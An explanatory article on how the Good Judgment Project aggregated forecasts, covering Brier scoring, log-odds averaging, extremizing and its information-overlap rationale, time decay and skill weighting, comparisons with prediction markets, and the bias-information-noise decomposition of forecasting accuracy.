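# How the Good Judgment Project combined forecasts: weighting, log-odds averaging and extremizing

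## Why an average of forecasts beats most of its members and is still too cautious

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a research team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, that collected probability forecasts of world events from thousands of volunteers and combined them into a single probability for each question. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, to find better ways to elicit probabilities from a crowd and combine them. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that IARPA supported five university teams and that GJP gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, such as who would take office as president of Russia in 2012. GJP won by a wide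 margin every year. Mellers and colleagues credit its choice of forecasters, the training it gave them, its use of teams, its elite teams of "superforecasters" (the top 2 per cent each year) and its algorithms for combining forecasts. The algorithms averaged the crowd's forecasts and then pushed the average further towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing, which made the final forecast more confident than the crowd's average.

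IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who put a 60 per cent chance on Bashar al-Assad remaining president of Syria. The score is 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he goes. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. This version of the score runs from 0 to 1; another adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by saying 90. Extremizing is therefore puzzling at first, because it seems to apply the same exaggeration by formula.

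### What averaging gains

Suppose an event happens, and two people had given it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 0.75, which scores 0.0625. The improvement follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts and either outcome:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − mean squared distance of the members from their average

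Here each forecast differs from the average by 0.15, whose square is 0.0225, and 0.085 minus 0.0225 is 0.0625. We can prove the identity by splitting each person's error into two parts, the difference between their forecast and the average, and the difference between the average and the outcome. Squaring the sum of these parts and averaging over people produces a cross term, which is zero because differences from an average add up to zero.

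So the average can never score worse than its members do on average, but it can still score worse than most of them. If three people give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to an event that happens, the average of 0.63 scores about 0.13, much worse than the 0.01 scored by the two who said 0.9. Over a series of questions, the average beats most members if different people are wrong on different questions. If the pair above swap forecasts on a second event that also happens, each says 0.6 once and 0.9 once. Each then has a mean score of 0.085, which is worse than the 0.0625 that the average scores on both events.

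In practice, different people do make the most accurate forecasts on different questions. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää cites a 1989 review by Robert Clemen that called the evidence for combining forecasts "virtually unanimous". The average does not always beat the single best forecaster, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. When IARPA (2017) released the tournament data, it reported that averaging the forecasts of people with the best track records outperforms individual forecasters.

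The identity also shows that the gain from averaging comes entirely from disagreement. If every member forecasts 0.6, the average is 0.6 and gets the same score as each member, however much they know between them.

### Two reasons to go further than the average

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a crowd's average forecast tends to be too close to 50%. The two reasons are random error on a scale that ends at 0% and 100%, and each forecaster's allowance for their own ignorance.

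The effect of random error is easiest to see in log odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.75 has 1.10, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60. Probabilities below 0.5 mirror these values with a minus sign, so 0.25 has −1.10. The scale has no end points. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio (how likely the evidence is if the event will happen, divided by how likely it is if the event will not), so each independent piece adds its own amount to the log odds.

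Now suppose that the right probability is 0.9 and that two people misjudge it by 1.5 in log odds, one upwards and one downwards. Their probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.67, which average 0.82. This mean is too low because a probability can't exceed 1, so near that limit the upward error changes the probability less than the downward error does. Around a right answer of 0.1 the same errors give a mean of 0.18, and around 0.5 they cancel, so random error pulls the mean towards 0.5 from both sides. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives 0.9. So does taking the median of a larger crowd whose errors fall evenly on either side, because the middle forecast is still 0.9.

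This account assumes that there is a "right" probability, which people perceive imperfectly. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, object that this amounts to assuming that all the forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. People forecasting an election differ mostly because they have read different things or used the same information differently.

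A forecaster who knows only a small part of the relevant facts should stay near 0.5, and a sensible one does. But a crowd of such forecasters may hold most of the facts between them, and each has held back because of facts that someone else had. Satopää gives the example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One sees only a scan, the other sees only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. A doctor who saw both clean results would go above 0.9. The mean, the median and the average of the log odds all stay at 0.9, because each lies between the lowest forecast and the highest. Baron and colleagues stress that a better choice of average can remove the distortion from random error but not the distortion from forecasters' missing information.

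A simple example shows how much accuracy averaging can lose. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and two people each get an independent clue that points the right way three times in four. Each forecasts 75 or 25 per cent, depending on the clue. Both are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 75 per cent chance happen 75 per cent of the time, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.188 on the 0 to 1 scale. Averaging their forecasts improves the score to 0.164. But the average is still too cautious when they agree, because when both say 75 per cent, the event happens 90 per cent of the time. Forecasting 90 per cent in those cases, 10 per cent when both say 25, and 50 per cent when they disagree would improve the score to 0.150.

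The result holds well beyond this model. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) builds on a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting for probabilities. It shows that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. A calibrated forecaster with no information always gives the base rate, and one with more information moves further from it. An aggregate that used everybody's information would therefore have to vary at least as much as the best-informed member's forecasts, but averaging reduces variation.

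### The extremizing formula

The usual remedy takes an aggregate probability p and replaces it with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is the extremizing factor. The odds of the new probability are p^a divided by (1 − p)^a, which is the old odds raised to the power a. Taking logarithms, the new log odds are a times the old ones. A factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor of 2 turns 75 per cent into 90 and 60 per cent into 69, and it leaves 50 per cent alone. A factor below 1 pulls the aggregate back towards the middle. GJP estimated its factor from data.

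Extremizing a crowd's forecast from 75 to 90 per cent improves the Brier score by about 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.25 if it does not. The change therefore improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 75 per cent occur more than 82.5 per cent of the time. It would worsen the average score of an individual who is already calibrated, but it helps a crowd average if the members have held back enough.

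Baron and colleagues found that this function can roughly undo both distortions, but the mean and the median need different factors. In the example of random error above, the mean of 0.82 needs a factor of about 1.44 to get back to 0.9, and the median needs no adjustment. When people are cautious because they lack information, the median needs extremizing too. In principle, comparing the two factors can therefore show how much of a crowd's caution comes from noise.

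### How much to push depends on who knows what

Two people start from a prior of 50 per cent, based on the knowledge everyone shares, and each finds evidence that raises their forecast to 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, so their average log-odds should be multiplied by a factor of 2. If they have read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence, so 75 per cent is already correct and the right factor is 1.

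Satopää and colleagues give the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees the flip should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two people watch the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they watch different flips of that coin and both see heads, it should be 4/5. Each person reports 2/3 in both cases, so a formula that uses only the reports gives the same result for both. Whoever combines the forecasts therefore has to assume something about information overlap, the extent to which the forecasters rely on the same evidence.

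Their general model treats everything knowable about a question as a pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the whole pool sums to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the total of some part of the pool and reports the probability that follows. A forecaster who sees nothing says 50 per cent, and one who sees the whole pool says 0 or 1 and is right. If every forecaster sees the same share d of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion v of their evidence in common, the best factor for N forecasters is

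g × √(1 − d) / √(1 − g × d), where g = N / ((N − 1) × v + 1)

The extremizing factor applies on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds but based on the normal distribution. If ten people each see 1 per cent of the pool of evidence, with no overlap, the factor is about 10.5. It falls to 1.8 if they have half of their evidence in common, and to 1.1 if they have nine tenths in common. Overlap matters far more here than the number of people. For a hundred people who share half of their evidence, the factor is 2.0, only slightly higher than for ten.

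In the model, extremizing sometimes makes the forecast worse, because for some combinations of evidence the average is already too bold. But Satopää and colleagues prove that, unless the forecasters all hold the same information, extremizing the probit average slightly is more likely to improve it than to harm it. They expect the best extremizing factor to rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to fall with collaboration, shared sources and the difficulty of the question. This fits GJP's observation that the average of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Superforecasters know a lot and share it with their teammates, so each forecast already reflects most of the team's information.

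Satopää and colleagues also tried the symmetric version on forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 questions from the tournament's second year, estimating the overlap for each question from the forecasts alone. The symmetric version had a lower Brier score than the plain average, the log-odds average or the probit average. They present this as an illustration rather than a thorough test, which seems right for one group of forecasters.

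### Away from the prior, not away from 0.5

All of these examples start from 50 per cent, and Satopää and colleagues assume the same prior in their model for simplicity. The result depends heavily on that prior. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mennen considers two experts who start at 10 per cent and each move up to 25 per cent on independent evidence. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each expert's evidence triples them, so together the evidence brings the odds to even and the right aggregate is 50 per cent. The extremizing formula with a factor of 2 instead gives 10 per cent, the probability both experts held before they saw any evidence.

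The fix is to push the average away from the prior. In log odds, the aggregate should be the prior plus *a* times the difference between the average and the prior. With a prior of 50 per cent, this reduces to the usual formula, because the log odds of 50 per cent are 0. Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as a shift away from the base rate. If it rains on 20 per cent of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 per cent, they would raise the forecast, even though 30 per cent is closer to 0 than to 100.

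The distinction matters for a tournament like IARPA's. Of the 123 questions in the superforecaster test, only 23, or 19 per cent, resolved "yes". If 19 per cent is a fair prior for a question, an average forecast of 25 per cent should move up, but the standard formula moves it down. The two versions move the forecast in the same direction for most low averages and nearly all high ones, which may be why the simpler one is still used.

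Mennen mainly objects to averaging log odds at all. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 per cent to a different event and 25 per cent to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each event about 32.5 per cent, so the three add up to about 97 per cent when they should add up to 100 per cent. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third. Commenters replied that you can rescale the three figures to add up to 100 per cent. Mennen answered that the first event's probability would then rise just because somebody had also asked about the other two.

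The complaint is sound, and it applies more strongly to extremizing. If three events each have a probability of one third, putting them separately through the formula with a factor of 2 gives 20 per cent each, for a total of 60. The formula again assumes a prior of a half, but the prior for three equal candidates is a third. The problem does not arise on a single yes-or-no question, because the probabilities from log-odds averaging for "yes" and "no" always sum to 1. The complaint also does not show that plain averaging is more accurate. One commenter simulated experts who check the same stream of news at random moments and report the probability at that time. The more extreme reports tend to come from experts who looked later and know more. Averaging log odds gives those reports extra weight, and it beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. Extremizing the average as well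 was not justified, because the latest expert already knew everything the others knew.

### When the aggregate should move inwards

Evidence that forecasters share can reduce how far their average should be moved away from the prior, and can even mean it should be moved towards the prior instead. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) call this anti-extremizing and set out conditions for it in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Every default rate is equally likely beforehand, so the prior is 50 per cent. Each analyst sees the records of two past borrowers. One sees two defaults and reports 75 per cent, and the other sees one default and reports 50 per cent. The average is 62.5 per cent.

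If the four records are all different, three of them are defaults and the correct probability is 0.667, which is further from 0.5 than the average. If the analysts have one record in common, it must be a default, because the first analyst saw only defaults. There are then only three records, two of them defaults, and the correct probability is 0.6. This is closer to 0.5 than the average, which includes the common default twice. Shared evidence does not always make the average too extreme, though. If both analysts had reported 3/4 with one record in common, all three borrowers would have defaulted, and the correct probability would have been 0.8.

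Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to predictions from three statistical algorithms, on about a million US mortgages and 73,000 used cars. It moved the average outwards in roughly 80 per cent of cases and inwards in the rest. It was barely more accurate than a conventional log-odds aggregate, with a logarithmic score (lower is better) of 0.2327 against 0.2329 on the mortgages. In the later version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), the share of inward moves ranges from 18 to 73 per cent across several data sets. Inward moves were much more common when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. Algorithms trained on the same records probably share more information than volunteers who follow different news, so these shares are a poor guide to human crowds. The base-rate finding is more useful, because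 anyone who knows the base rate can check whether the forecasts fall on both sides of it before choosing a factor.

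## The project's algorithms and how they scored in the tournament

GJP could not tell how much evidence its volunteers had in common, so it set its extremizing factor by checking forecasts against outcomes. Extremizing was the last of several steps. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that GJP's best algorithm in the first two years also discounted old forecasts and gave some forecasters more weight than others, depending on their past accuracy and how often they updated their forecasts.

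### From many forecasts to one

*Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes 2,365 GJP forecasters who answered 166 questions between September 2011 and May 2013. The average question stayed open for 102 days and attracted almost 800 people, but received only about 13.5 forecasts a day. People could revise their forecasts whenever they liked, but the typical person gave one forecast on a question and never changed it.

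Most of the forecasts on record at any moment are old, and old forecasts are much less accurate. Mellers and colleagues report that in the second year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.46 in a question's first week and 0.26 in its last. (These scores are on the 0 to 2 scale, where always answering 50 per cent gives 0.5.) People who said 100 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90 per cent of the time in the last fifth.

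GJP reduced the influence of older forecasts with exponential decay, which shrinks a forecast's weight by the same proportion each day. Ungar and colleagues (2012) found in *The Good Judgment Project* that a time constant of a couple of days worked best in most of their tests. With a constant of two days, the weight falls to 37 per cent after two days and to 5 per cent after six. Older forecasts are still needed because on some days there are too few new ones to use alone. With the same constant and a steady 13.5 forecasts a day, the total weight equals that of about 34 new forecasts.

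The next step gives more weight to better forecasters. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, GJP researcher Pavel Atanasov says the weights came from each person's track record and "behavioral patterns". How often someone updates is a useful pattern because it can be observed before any question has resolved. In the second year, superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

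This invented example has four forecasters. The skill weight reflects both past accuracy and frequent updating, and the final weight is the decay weight times the skill weight.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Age of forecast | Decay weight | Skill weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | today | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Ben | 65% | today | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Carla | 70% | 2 days | 0.37 | 2 | 0.74 |
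| Dan | 30% | 6 days | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The plain average of the four forecasts is 61 per cent. Decay raises it to 71, mainly because Dan's old forecast gets almost no weight. The skill weights raise it to 73. Extremizing with a factor of 3, which cubes the odds, then raises it to 95.

| Step | Aggregate | Brier score if the event happens (0 to 1) | Brier score if it does not (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
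| Plain average | 61% | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| With decay | 71% | 0.083 | 0.508 |
| With skill weights | 73% | 0.071 | 0.539 |
| Extremized, factor 3 | 95% | 0.002 | 0.912 |

The last step changes the forecast by far the most and is the riskiest. It improves the expected score only if events whose weighted average forecast is 73 per cent happen more than about 84 per cent of the time.

### Which steps helped most

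Ungar and colleagues tested these steps on the tournament's first year. They recruited over 2,000 people and randomly assigned each to training in probability, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of working: forecasting alone, forecasting alone but seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, trading in a prediction market, or working in an online team of 15 to 20 people who explained their reasoning to each other. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, as did seeing other people's forecasts, but working in a team improved it more.

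The researchers applied different formulas to the forecasts. Extremizing the weighted average, with a factor of 3 to 4, helped most, and decay also helped. Weighting people by their results on tests of intelligence, personality, numeracy and political knowledge helped least, even though strong forecasters scored higher on several of those tests. People's ratings of their own expertise also added little. Forecasters had some idea of when they were ignorant but were poor at judging how much they knew compared with others.

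The low ranking of the test scores is little evidence about weighting by past accuracy, because in the first year there was no earlier season to provide a track record. The size of the extremizing factor also calls for some caution. Random assignment makes the comparison between teams and individuals fair, but it doesn't stop a formula from overfitting, or matching chance features of the data used to tune it. Ungar and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for testing the tuned formulas. They do report that the results were not very sensitive to the exact settings, and they doubt that a factor of 3 to 4 is best for every problem.

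### Averaging first or transforming first

An algorithm can extremize the average forecast, or extremize each person's forecast and then average the results. Ungar and colleagues found that extremizing the average worked much better. Taking the median of the forecasts came a close second.

In the invented example, without weights, averaging the forecasts first and then cubing the odds gives 80 per cent. Cubing each person's odds first and then averaging the probabilities gives 71 per cent. The second procedure again tends to give too cautious a result because it ends by averaging probabilities.

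Another IARPA-funded project, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), seemed to get the opposite result. Its researchers had forecasts from 1,401 volunteers on 176 questions. They adjusted forecasts with a two-parameter formula, fitting it on 90 per cent of the questions and testing it on the other 10 per cent, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. Their best simple method adjusted each person's forecast first and then averaged the log odds. Its Brier score was 0.112 on the 0 to 1 scale, 26.7 per cent better than the plain average, which scored about 0.153. Averaging the probabilities first and then adjusting the result improved the score by 21.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8.8 to 35.4).

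The two findings conflict less than they seem to. When the ACES researchers averaged probabilities, they also did better by averaging first, since adjusting first gave an improvement of only 19.7 per cent. Adjusting first appeared to do better only when they averaged log odds. But their adjustment multiplies everyone's log odds by the same number and then adds a second number, so adjusting before averaging log odds gives exactly the same answer as adjusting afterwards. The 26.7 per cent figure therefore supports averaging log odds but is not evidence about the order.

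Ungar and colleagues had trouble with log odds partly because a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent has infinite log odds, so one such forecast can determine the whole average. The ACES researchers replaced these forecasts with 0.1 and 99.9 per cent before averaging, but very confident forecasts still have a lot of influence. If Ana said 99.9 per cent instead of 80, the weighted average of the probabilities would rise from 73 to 84 per cent, while the weighted average of the log odds, converted back to a probability, would rise from 74 to 98 per cent.

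The two projects also corrected for different things. GJP's formula leaves a forecast of 50 per cent unchanged. The fitted ACES formula multiplied log odds by only 1.16 but also subtracted about 0.70. This turns 50 per cent into 33, 80 into 71 and 20 into 9, mostly by shifting forecasts towards "no". All 176 questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and most of the events did not happen. Much of the 26.7 per cent may therefore come from correcting forecasters' tendency to expect too much change, which GJP's formula cannot correct.

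The ACES researchers also tried giving each person their own adjustment. The improvement rose slightly, to 28.2 per cent, but this version did worse than the simpler one on 131 of the 176 questions. Most people had answered too few questions for a personal adjustment to help much.

### The one-parameter logit model

GJP also developed a method that averages log odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, start from a model of how people arrive at their forecasts and derive the formula from it. Each person's log odds are the right log odds divided by a number *a*, plus a random error:

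forecaster's log odds = right log odds / a + error

If the errors average out to zero, the best estimate of the right log odds is

aggregate log odds = a × average of the forecasters' log odds

The extremizing factor, *a*, is applied to the average of the log odds instead of the average of the probabilities. It has the same value for every forecaster and every question. The researchers estimate it from questions with known outcomes by finding the value that makes those outcomes most likely, as in a logistic regression with a slope and no intercept. Fitting only one number reduces the risk of overfitting.

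Satopää and colleagues tested the formula on 69 geopolitical events, using forecasts from over 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used methods. These included the mean, the median and two more elaborate formulas, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong post that reviews the paper. The post gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the factor with the best Brier score. An aggregate of 75 per cent becomes 78 per cent at the bottom of that range and almost 99 per cent at the top, so the results support extremizing much more firmly than they support any particular amount. The post also notes that the real forecasts did not follow the distribution that the model assumes, so the formula's good results are a reason to use it but don't show that the model correctly describes how people forecast.

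A factor above 1 implies that forecasters are underconfident compared with someone who has all the information available at the time, which is the standard used in *Probability aggregation in time-series*. Mellers and colleagues instead compared GJP forecasters' confidence with how often they were right, and found them somewhat overconfident. On yes-or-no questions, the outcome they favoured happened less often than they said it would at every level of confidence, and the gap was widest at 100 per cent. Both findings can be true because a person can be too sure given what they know and still be closer to 50 per cent than someone with all the information would be. This may be another reason why extremizing each person's forecast did badly in Ungar and colleagues' tests, since it would exaggerate individual overconfidence.

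*Probability aggregation in time-series* extends the model to forecasts that arrive over weeks or months. Each question has a hidden "right" log odds, which changes from day to day:

today's log odds = g × yesterday's log odds + random shock

If *g* is above 1, the log odds drift away from zero as the deadline approaches and the answer becomes clearer. The method groups forecasters into five levels of self-reported expertise, each with its own multiplier for under- or overconfidence. It first estimates the hidden path of each question, then rescales all the paths by the number that gives the best accuracy score across all questions. GJP's simpler algorithm discounts older forecasts at the same rate for every question, whereas this method weights them according to how fast the log odds seem to be changing and how much forecasters disagree. It can also handle days with no forecasts.

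Lichtendahl and colleagues call such extremizing formulas heuristics, because they do not follow from Bayesian principles and so may not be the best available. They also mention that IARPA's 2018 Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge used such methods as benchmarks, which seems a fair measure of how well the logit model had done.

### Formulas against prediction markets

A prediction market combines opinions without any of these formulas. People trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, and a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent. Anyone who thinks the price is too low can buy, which pushes it up. Traders who do well have more money to bet later, so the market also gives more weight to people with a good record. If markets already did all this well, prediction polls would have little to offer. (A prediction poll asks people for probabilities, scores them and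 combines the forecasts by formula.)

Ungar and colleagues found that in the tournament's first year, the plain average of the teams' forecasts was less accurate than the prediction market. After weighting, decay and extremizing, the teams' forecasts were the most accurate.

Atanasov then led a longer comparison, published in 2017 as *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. Over two seasons, he and his colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, forecast alone or forecast in a team, and compared accuracy on 261 events. They left out superforecasters, whom GJP moved into a separate group at the end of each season. In both seasons, market prices beat the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market when the researchers applied decay, weights for past performance and recalibration. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long questions,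 and in the last few weeks before a question was resolved, polls and markets were about equally accurate.

Forecasters were randomly assigned, so the team poll probably didn't win because better forecasters joined the teams. However, the experiment compared raw market prices with poll forecasts that had been corrected in several ways, and recalibrating the prices might have helped the market too. The result is good evidence that a team poll with a well-designed algorithm can beat a market as people usually run one, but it does not show that the traders knew less than the team members.

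Traders seem to have information that market prices do not reflect. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared market prices with probabilities that the same traders stated directly. Combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. The same people supplied both, so the gain cannot be due to differences in skill between two groups.

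The design of a market also affects its accuracy. The 2017 comparison used a continuous double auction, in which a trade needs a buyer and a seller who agree on a price. With few traders, the price can become outdated. An alternative is a logarithmic market scoring rule, under which an automated market maker always offers to trade. For a yes-or-no question, each contract someone buys from it moves the log odds of the price by a fixed amount. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared the two designs in a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market with the automated market maker was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

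The researchers used this better design for their main test, in the tournament's fourth and final season. They compared superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, with some of each in markets and some in team polls. They had used the first three seasons to choose the superforecasters and tune the algorithm's parameters, so the fourth season's outcomes could not influence either choice. This time the markets and the polls were statistically tied. Superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters in both systems, although the ordinary crowds were three times as large, and this difference was much bigger than the one between markets and polls.

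The better market design may partly explain why the polls lost their lead, though a statistical tie does not rule out a modest difference. GJP chose superforecasters for their accuracy, so the comparison between them and ordinary forecasters could not be randomised. Superforecasters also updated their forecasts far more often than other people. The result therefore shows the value of identifying such people and having them work together, but it does not separate their skill from their effort.

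Markets and polls can both identify top forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues followed top performers from each into a later season, when both groups forecast in a poll and did about equally well. Below the top 2 per cent, people's rankings were more consistent from season to season in polls than in markets, where a single large bet can make up much of a trader's gains or losses.

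## What the gains consist of: bias, information and noise

Two ways of combining forecasts can improve the Brier score by the same amount for different reasons. One may cancel random errors, while the other combines evidence held by different forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a statistical model, BIN, to separate such reasons. It compares two groups of forecasters and divides the difference in their accuracy into bias (systematic error), information (variation in forecasts that is correlated with the outcomes) and noise (variation that is not).

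### An example with coins

Suppose someone flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A person who knows nothing more should say 25 per cent. A person who hears the first result should say 0 per cent after tails and 50 per cent after heads. Over many rounds, the second person's forecasts have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two move together, is also 0.0625. This covariance is the forecaster's information, and the remaining variance, here zero, is noise.

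A biased forecaster might believe that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After hearing the first result, they say 0 or 60 per cent, which averages 30 instead of 25. A noisy forecaster hears two results and thinks both matter, but one comes from an unrelated coin. They say 100 per cent after two heads and 0 otherwise. Their average forecast is still 25 per cent, so there is no bias, and the information is still 0.0625, because only one of the results matters. But the variance of the forecasts is 0.1875, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

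The cost of the noise follows from the expected Brier score, which on the 0 to 1 scale used throughout this section equals

variance of the outcome − information + noise + bias²

A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses and always says 25 per cent scores 0.1875, the variance of the outcome. Hearing the first toss improves the score to 0.125. The noisy forecaster scores 0.25, which is worse than always saying 25 per cent.

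Suppose that many forecasters are estimating the probability that two coin tosses both land heads. They all hear the result of the first toss, but each mistakes a different, irrelevant toss for the second. Their average forecast will be close to 50 per cent if the first toss is heads and 0 if it is tails, so averaging removes the noise and keeps the information. But averaging cannot combine different evidence. If half the forecasters knew only the first toss and the other half only the second, then after two heads everyone would say 50 per cent and the average would be 50 per cent, even though their combined evidence makes the outcome certain.

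### The model and its main assumption

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a large bias leaves little room for noise, which makes the two hard to separate. The BIN model therefore works on the probit scale, which has no end points. Like the information-overlap model, it assumes a hidden sum of all past and future evidence, Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect version of this sum, Z. The three components are

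bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − information

Z\* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing the outcome in advance. The forecaster reports

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ converts a probit value into a probability.

This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, and so take Z at face value. The model needs this assumption because people who knew how biased and noisy they were would correct for it. We then couldn't distinguish their forecasts from those of unbiased, noise-free people with less information, however much data we had. Satopää and colleagues argue that the Brier score rewards people for removing errors they know about, so any that remain should be unknown to them. This is plausible for specific mistakes, but less so for a general sense of being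 unreliable, which could lead someone to hedge every forecast.

On the probit scale, the benefit of reducing noise depends on how much information the forecaster has, so the contributions of bias, information and noise do not simply add up. Suppose one group guesses 0 or 100 per cent at random, for a score of 0.5, and another is always right, for a score of 0. If the first group is given full information but stays infinitely noisy, its score does not change, and removing the noise afterwards lowers it by the whole 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the group always says 50 per cent, which lowers its score by 0.25, and adding information then lowers it by the other 0.25. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, average each contribution over all the orders, which here gives 0.375 for noise and 0.125 for information.

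### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to GJP forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and recoded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. About 19 per cent resolved "yes". The last three columns of the table give each component's contribution as a percentage of the first group's expected Brier score.

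| Comparison | Questions | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained, trained | 191 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained, trained | 87 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals, teams | 87 | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals, teams | 191 | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
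| Trained teams, superforecasters | 140 | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals, superforecasters | 140 | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction contributes the most in every row. It makes up nearly 90 per cent of the gain from training individuals and about half of the superforecasters' advantage. The next table shows the estimated changes in the components, with 95 per cent credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right).

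| Comparison | Fall in bias | Rise in information | Fall in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained, trained | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Teams: untrained, trained | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.45) |
| Untrained: individuals, teams | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) | 0.33 (0.16 to 0.50) |
| Trained: individuals, teams | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.18) | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
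| Trained teams, superforecasters | 0.11 (−0.26 to 0.35) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.22) | 0.37 (0.21 to 0.55) |
| Untrained individuals, superforecasters | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.51) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, which is surprising because it was meant to reduce biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Part of the explanation is that, in the model, bias means only that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Overconfidence counts as noise, because people who mistake random variation for evidence make forecasts that are too extreme. Training that made people less overconfident would therefore appear as a reduction in noise.

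GJP did not pick superforecasters at random, and very noisy forecasters could hardly have qualified, so the last two rows show how superforecasters differ from other people, not the effect of putting them in elite teams. The intervals for bias in those rows also include zero, so its contributions of 10 and 15 per cent are uncertain. In the final ten days of a question, superforecasters were more biased than trained teams because their probabilities were too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were competing for first place and cut small probabilities to almost zero, accepting an occasional large penalty in exchange for many small gains.

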